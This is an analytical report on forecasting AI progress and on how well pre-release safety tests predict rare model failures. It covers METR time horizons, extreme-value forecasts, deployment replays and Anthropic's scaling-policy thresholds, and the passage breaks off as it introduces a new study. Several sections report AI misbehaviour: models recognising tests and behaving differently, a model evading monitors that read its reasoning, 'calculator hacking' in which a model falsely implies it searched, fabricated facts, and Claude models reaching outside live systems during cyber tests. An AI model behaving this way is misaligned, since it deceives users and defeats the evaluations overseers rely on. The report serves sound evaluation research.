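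The staff were right to worry about the measurement, since Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's tasks in May. The January median of 24 hours was probably too low, but these tasks can't show by how much. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates 87 hours for Mythos Preview by converting its gain on a capability index into 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the relation between the index and the horizon still holds beyond the longest tasks.

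Cotra also predicted in January that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 by the end of 2026. It had reached 174 by November. Her forecast was five points too low, or about four months of progress at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year.

### The plateau that was due in July

The simplest of the S-curves that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 failed almost immediately, because Opus 4.6 was already well above the curve's limit of a few hours. The version with separate curves for basic ability and reasoning did not fail so quickly. It stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. The result for Mythos Preview in May therefore does little to show whether that version or METR's trend is right, and by the time the two forecasts separated, METR's tasks could no longer measure the leading models.

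Other measures show no plateau. The record on Epoch's index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, which is about ten months of progress at the earlier rate. Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there was no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. If growth continues, one can always say that a breakthrough must have happened, so the forecast is testable only if someone defines in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

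### Who was too low and who was too high

In 2025, Epoch AI published a projection that the best FrontierMath score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* highlighted this projection because a single model would then match Epoch's estimated cap for all 2025 models combined. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, so the projection was either on time or slightly too cautious. But that score is on the corrected version of the benchmark, on which every model scores higher.

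Many forecasters expected far less progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including his own. Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. The revenue figures are annualised.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
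| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
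| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI researchers | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Revenue grew faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out to be too high.

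I would be careful about ranking the groups on this evidence. They answered different questions, and the leaders' predictions were often public remarks, which are easier to interpret generously than a number on a form. The researchers were selected for having published at top conferences, which doesn't require forecasting skill. The outcomes are also closely related. If models improve faster than expected, scores, time horizons and revenue are all likely to exceed their forecasts, so seven forecasts that were too low are much weaker evidence than seven independent mistakes would be.

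Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a score climbs once it has left the bottom of an S-curve. A gain in ability that raises a model's score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to almost 20%, though people might intuitively expect about 12%.

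### When the rate itself changes

A constant trend can describe the past well and still give bad forecasts for years after the pace changes. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year for two years and then 26.6, which is 1.9 times as fast. Six months after the change, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements from the whole period rises only about 15 points a year. A year after that, the index is about 15 points above the line.

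That error is large when converted to task length. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five index points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a forecaster who trusted the line would expect a horizon about eight times too short. Fitting only the last six months would avoid this, but so short a period contains few models, and a single strong release can look like a new trend.

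The factor of 1.9 comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

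If the old rate was 14 points a year, the interval implies a gain of 21 to 39 points over the next year. By Naam's rule of thumb, the time horizon would be about 12 times longer at the top of that range than at the bottom.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) also lists several doubts that METR itself raised and that the interval doesn't cover. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's data also included models that Anthropic had not released, and an earlier estimate without them was 1.7. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative before publishing the report. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can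 explain much of the acceleration by increased spending and other inputs.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch reports.

Some acceleration seems well established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted constant and accelerating curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. That change came before the one METR estimated, which few people foresaw. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3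 times in 2026.

### Do higher scores mean more finished work?

A forecaster can predict every benchmark result correctly and still misjudge what models are useful for. The best evidence on this is OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

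Drawing an S-curve like METR's through the two rates for each month gives rough time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. That is nearly as fast as METR's trend, but the horizons are far shorter. Mythos Preview had already reached about 16 hours on METR's tasks in the spring.

On the same curves, the 80% horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so this measure hardly improved. Both numbers lie far outside the range of the data, and I wouldn't rely on them. Still, they show how two people could look at the same company and disagree about whether its agents are improving quickly.

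Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting its figures upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from the capability index gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. This gap is his main evidence against METR's chart, and he finds that it is growing.

I think Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand to a model. I am less sure that the forecasts were wrong about the models, because METR and OpenAI count hours differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, this could explain a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap. The remaining factor of about three is between one and two doublings,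 or well under a year of progress at recent rates. Naam replies that ten was the top of the estimated range, and that the gap is larger than even that.

Success also varies by kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Benchmarks can also understate what models can do on tasks that suit them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on large software tasks with easily checked results at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, though its author had expected a factor of four. A single time horizon forecast can therefore be much too high or too low for a particular user, depending on their tasks.

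What counts as success also differs between METR's tests and OpenAI's offices. A program marks the results of most METR tasks, while at OpenAI someone has to use the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, for January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would have cut that success rate by more than half.

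Even the rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret, because the researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that the researchers' choices may have changed as the models improved. The rates overstate the improvement if researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, but understate it if they started delegating harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI could check for this bias by giving the March and October models the same sample of tasks and having the same people judge the results.

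METR ran a broadly similar controlled experiment in early 2025, but it compared work with and without AI instead of two generations of models. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's summary. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Machine learning experts had forecast that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists had forecast 39%, but the developers took 19% longer with AI.

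Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19% slowdown is out of date. But the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic's employees recently reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR treats that figure as very weak evidence.

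## Can a small test predict the worst behaviour of a widely used model?

A company may test a model on thousands of questions before release, and users may then send it billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this difference in scale as a major difficulty in designing safety tests. Users will also send many kinds of request that nobody thought to test.

### What a test without failures shows

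Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. At that rate, a million uses would still include about 3,000 failures.

For n clean trials the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the bound to one in a million therefore requires about three million clean trials.

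The same arithmetic applies to a reported rate of 0%. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a big improvement, but if the test had 100 cases, the upper bound would still be 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

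### From yes or no to a probability

Counting failures treats all trials without a failure alike, even if the model nearly failed in some of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test.

They start by estimating an elicitation probability p for each test query, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert each probability into a score,

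ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Next they take the ten highest scores and compare each with S(ψ), the share of queries that score at least that high. Through these ten points they fit the straight line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The highest score among n queries in real use should be near the level that one query in n reaches. Setting S = 1/n in the line gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts this score back into a probability.

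In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. On the straight line, −ln p then shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
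| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.23 | 29% |

The straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel shape by analogy with training, where loss falls as a power of the amount of computing used, since trying more queries is a little like optimising for longer. This makes the line plausible, but only data can show whether a particular model follows it.

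The line also forecasts the total risk. If the queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ of getting a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even if each query is very unlikely to get one. With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and used it to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

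For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which means assuming that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
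| Chance of at least one bad reply | 19 | 330 |

The log-normal method does worse because the many harmless queries in the middle determine the shape of its tail. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

Of the straight-line forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, but a minority of very large misses raised the average error to 47-fold. Most of the probabilities being forecast were tiny, because the team usually measured the chance of one exact sentence. In absolute terms, the average errors were below two percentage points.

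Matching an exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and counted those that contained a revealing keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a reply were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. The forecasts also flagged 75% of the most important cases, in which a query that worked more than half the time appeared only in the larger set of queries.

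The team also tried 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, their method's estimate of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no tested prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, the average error was 14 points for their method and 18 for the log-normal method. When the team averaged the answers to ten questions, the log-normal method was slightly more accurate in percentage points.

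These experiments extrapolate by a factor of at most about a thousand. Predicting behaviour over a billion uses from 1,000 test queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their method could do this, but nobody has checked.

The straight-line forecasts tended to be too high, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why. The method treats the highest-scoring of 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,000 event. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, that query is actually about 1.8 times rarer, while the tenth-highest is only about 5% rarer than the method assumes. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do.

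### Cheaper measurements of rare replies

Sampling hundreds of replies to every query is expensive, and even 500 will usually miss a reply with a probability of one in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get around this with importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by

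probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each of those replies is a thousand times less likely under the real model. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. Counting each as 0.001 gives an estimate of 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but it requires access to the model's weights.

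The team then used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to forecast the worst case among the rest, and the forecasts were close. This was an easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so different wordings of the same request probably ended up in both sets.

### When the test misses a kind of request

The wording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully. When another model rephrased the question, without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance rose to 19% for one of the 25 versions. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have concluded that Phi-4 almost never gives a harmful reply to this question.

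A small test can also miss whole categories of request. If one query in 10,000 belongs to some unusual and dangerous kind, a random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about a hundred. When the test contains none, the line through its ten highest scores describes only the ordinary queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that this makes the forecast too low. A bend in the tail can make it either too low or too high. The straight line underestimates scores that rise faster and faster as queries get rarer, and overestimates scores that level off.

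They also tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Using prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had extrapolated much further with fewer underestimates, but they used queries that a model wrote from a single template for each substance. Real users' prompts are more varied, so the WildChat result is probably the better guide to public use.

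Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method, fine-tuning it so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the line. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's other replies. But training for predictability alone can make the model less safe. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, a version of the training without safeguards made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

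### When the model recognises the test

These forecasts all assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in one set of Anthropic's tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Even then, the model did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its good results.

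thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so counts of evaluation awareness based on that reasoning may be too low.

In the worst case, this makes the zero-failure bound far too low. Suppose a model recognises 99% of the trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about ten of 1,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 26%.

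Recognition rates that high are realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from ordinary use. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act on it, so the 26% is an extreme.

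### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most of these clues by testing a new model on real conversations with the previous one. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same checker examines its actual conversations.

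The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, the team improved the simulation after the release but finalized its forecasts before looking at the results. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
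|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low. Four others of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all four were also too low, which is more dangerous in a safety forecast than being too high.

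The simulation predicted the direction of changes in rates more accurately than OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which one kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven.

A naive forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but was no better overall on the team's main statistical measure. It did better on eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer needs a forecast mainly for those categories, but can't know in advance which they are.

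To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates still differed from those in real use, so changes in what users asked could not be the main cause. The largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed the difference it suspects most, and forecasts for later releases can show whether that was enough.

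Tools make realistic replays harder, because the files or websites a model needs may have changed since the original conversation. For OpenAI's coding agent, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and other records. The imitation was good enough that a model tasked with identifying the real version did no better than chance.

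Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still surprisingly good for conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024.

### What replays still miss

The team also searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that the search should detect anything more common than about 2.9 cases per 100,000. The simple zero-failure bound would be 0.4 per 100,000. Their threshold is higher because they assumed a new behaviour must appear at least ten times for the search to detect it reliably, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour just below their threshold would still occur almost 2,900 times in 100 million conversations.

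Williams and colleagues point out that a plain replay of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is the idea behind importance sampling. Even this would not reveal failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because the old conversations contain no occasion to use it.

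In the comparison with real use, the same checker produces both the forecast and the observed rate. If it fails to detect some clever deception, both figures will be too low and may still agree perfectly. The study also left out business customers, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files.

### How often and how bad

A forecast of how often failures occur gives every failure in a category equal weight. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a reply that contains the keyword counts as one failure, whether it gives a vague hint or complete instructions.

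Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how the probability of a bad reply falls as its severity rises. They begin with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate similar prompts from them and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next threshold, the probability of a random prompt passing the third is one in 1,000. The method can take as few as 200 trials. But they measured severity by the length or repetitiveness of a reply, which is easy to put on a scale and matters because such replies waste computing. Their prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, so they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

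Harm to other people is much harder to predict from a small test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models reached the live systems of outside organisations. That rate, about two per 100,000 runs, is far below the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of missing all three incidents.

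The severity of these incidents also depended on a mistake in the set-up, which gave the test systems live internet access even though the models had been told that they were in a simulation. In a properly isolated test, the same actions at the same rate would not have reached any real company.

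## What can tests still rule out when a model passes nearly all of them?

For several years, a developer's simplest reason for releasing a new model was that it couldn't do anything catastrophic. Developers usually supported this with a rule-out argument, which says that any model with a certain dangerous ability would pass certain tests, so a model that fails them lacks the ability. For example, a model that could replace a junior AI researcher should be able to make a piece of training code run much faster. If a model can't do that, developers don't need to test it on a month-long project.

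The argument assumes that a model must be able to pass the tests to pose the danger, that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability, and that the model is far enough from posing the danger that improvements before the next test won't get it there. All three assumptions have become harder to defend as scores have risen.

### What a failed test is worth

A dangerous model might fail any given test through bad luck or an odd gap in its skills, so a failure never strictly rules out danger. But it can still be useful evidence. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass a certain test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 3%, whereas a pass raises that chance only to 28%.

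A test like this is useful mainly while models fail it. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its announcement of a rewritten safety policy. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence of high risk either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

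### How much better elicitation has added

A failed test is also weaker evidence of a limit if a better set-up would have produced a pass. For example, one task in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 was to speed up a kernel, the low-level code that does a model's arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a fourfold speedup takes a human expert about an hour, a 200-fold speedup about eight hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The table compares this task with others on which testers changed only the set-up.

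| Model and test | Change in the set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, kernel task | Experimental harness | 190× | 427× |
| Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Low to maximum effort | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenAI's own harness | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | Prompt asking for thorough work | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Opus 4.6, MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | High to maximum effort | 62.7% | 59.5% |

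With the new harness, the model's result on the kernel task rose from the equivalent of just under eight hours of human work to more than 40. The gains on the other tests were too small to suggest such a large increase, and on MCP-Atlas extra effort lowered the score.

Anthropic tests versions of the model without safety training, so that refusals don't hide an ability, and it counts the best score any version reached. For its AI research tasks, it runs 30 attempts and usually reports the best one. These steps deal with refusals and bad luck, but they can't show what the model could do with a better harness that nobody has written yet.

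Poor elicitation mattered less when models were far from the thresholds. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in past tests, but thought the risk had still been low because even a much better set-up would not have pushed those models past the thresholds. That defence was reasonable, but it stops working as models get close to the thresholds.

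### How much room to leave

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold without surprising advances in techniques applied after training. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

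A fourfold margin runs out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and training efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the same margin lasts less than four months.

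Evaluators can also express the margin in task length. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a model's time horizon grows by a factor of about 2.6 in six months. If a danger began at a horizon of 40 hours, evaluators would want to show that the model's horizon was below about 15 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to show any margin.

Under Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of using a fourfold trigger. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and it decides what counts as significant. This approach avoids putting too much trust in one number, but outsiders will find it harder to say that a test came too late.

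Other developers have made similar promises. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the features these policies share include tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities and rules on when to run them, typically during training, before release and after release.

### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

Under version 2.2, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. To rule this out, Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks, because a model that couldn't do them could hardly do the job. The table shows six tasks from the set, with Opus 4.6's best result on each.

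| Task | Threshold | Human time at the threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100× | 1 to 8 hours | 427× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 4 to 8 hours | 34× |
| Write a harness that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 4 hours | 22.0 |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | – | 5.86 |
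| Write a compiler for a new language (complex tests) | 90% | 40 hours | 65.8% |

For a second set of research tasks, Anthropic had chosen a cautious cutoff of 0.6. If a model scored below it, Anthropic could be confident that the model couldn't do the job. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, slightly higher than its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence that a model was below the capability threshold.

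There were still some failures, and one shows why a failed test isn't always conclusive. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have considered the threshold ruled out if a model couldn't do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. It checked this with 45 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, with a pass mark of half. Opus 4.6 solved 21.2 on average, just short of the 22.5 required. Taken literally, this result rules out the whole threshold. But the same model had done more than 40 hours' worth of kernel work, so the failure probably reflects those 45 problems more than the model's limits, and Anthropic didn't base its conclusion on it.

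### Sixteen colleagues

The judgement came to depend mainly on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness and tools. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Staff said Opus 4.6 had trouble managing a week-long task with the usual ambiguities, revising its plans and finding simple solutions, although several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job.

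METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, yet few would say that a 40% chance rules something out. One of the five people Anthropic contacted also never directly answered the question again, so "none of the 16" was inaccurate.

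Anthropic didn't ask the other eleven whether they had misunderstood the question too, so the follow-up could only move the result in one direction. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But it thought the wording of the survey might have made low answers more likely, since the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that people can judge such things well. In its own experiment in early 2025, developers had believed AI made them faster when it had slowed them down.

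The reasoning also had a gap, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out an enormous speedup in AI progress. A model that ran all the experiments could cause such a speedup even if people still chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on its own measurements and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Months of public use provide good evidence, but a developer can't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

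In this case, a mistake about the threshold would have changed less than one might expect. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wasn't sure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it decided to write a report on sabotage risks anyway. The evidence seems to support the view in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next generation.

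### From task scores to the pace of progress

Anthropic said in the Opus 4.6 card that it would discontinue the first set of research tasks, but it still listed all six in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from February 2026. By July, it had changed what it was trying to rule out.

The thresholds in Anthropic's version 3.4 no longer use the entry-level researcher as a standard. The new threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

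Measuring the pace of progress avoids the problem of running out of harder tasks, but the pace has to be estimated from a short and noisy series of models. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic was a 1.9-fold speedup, with an interval that extended above and below the threshold of two. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, while Anthropic's definition calls for comparison with a period of fast progress. So it can also be unclear whether a developer has crossed the new threshold, and Anthropic may already be in that position.

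### Learning from correct answers

Models that all solve the same tasks may still solve them in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs and partners including the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether these differences are enough to predict how models will do on harder tasks.

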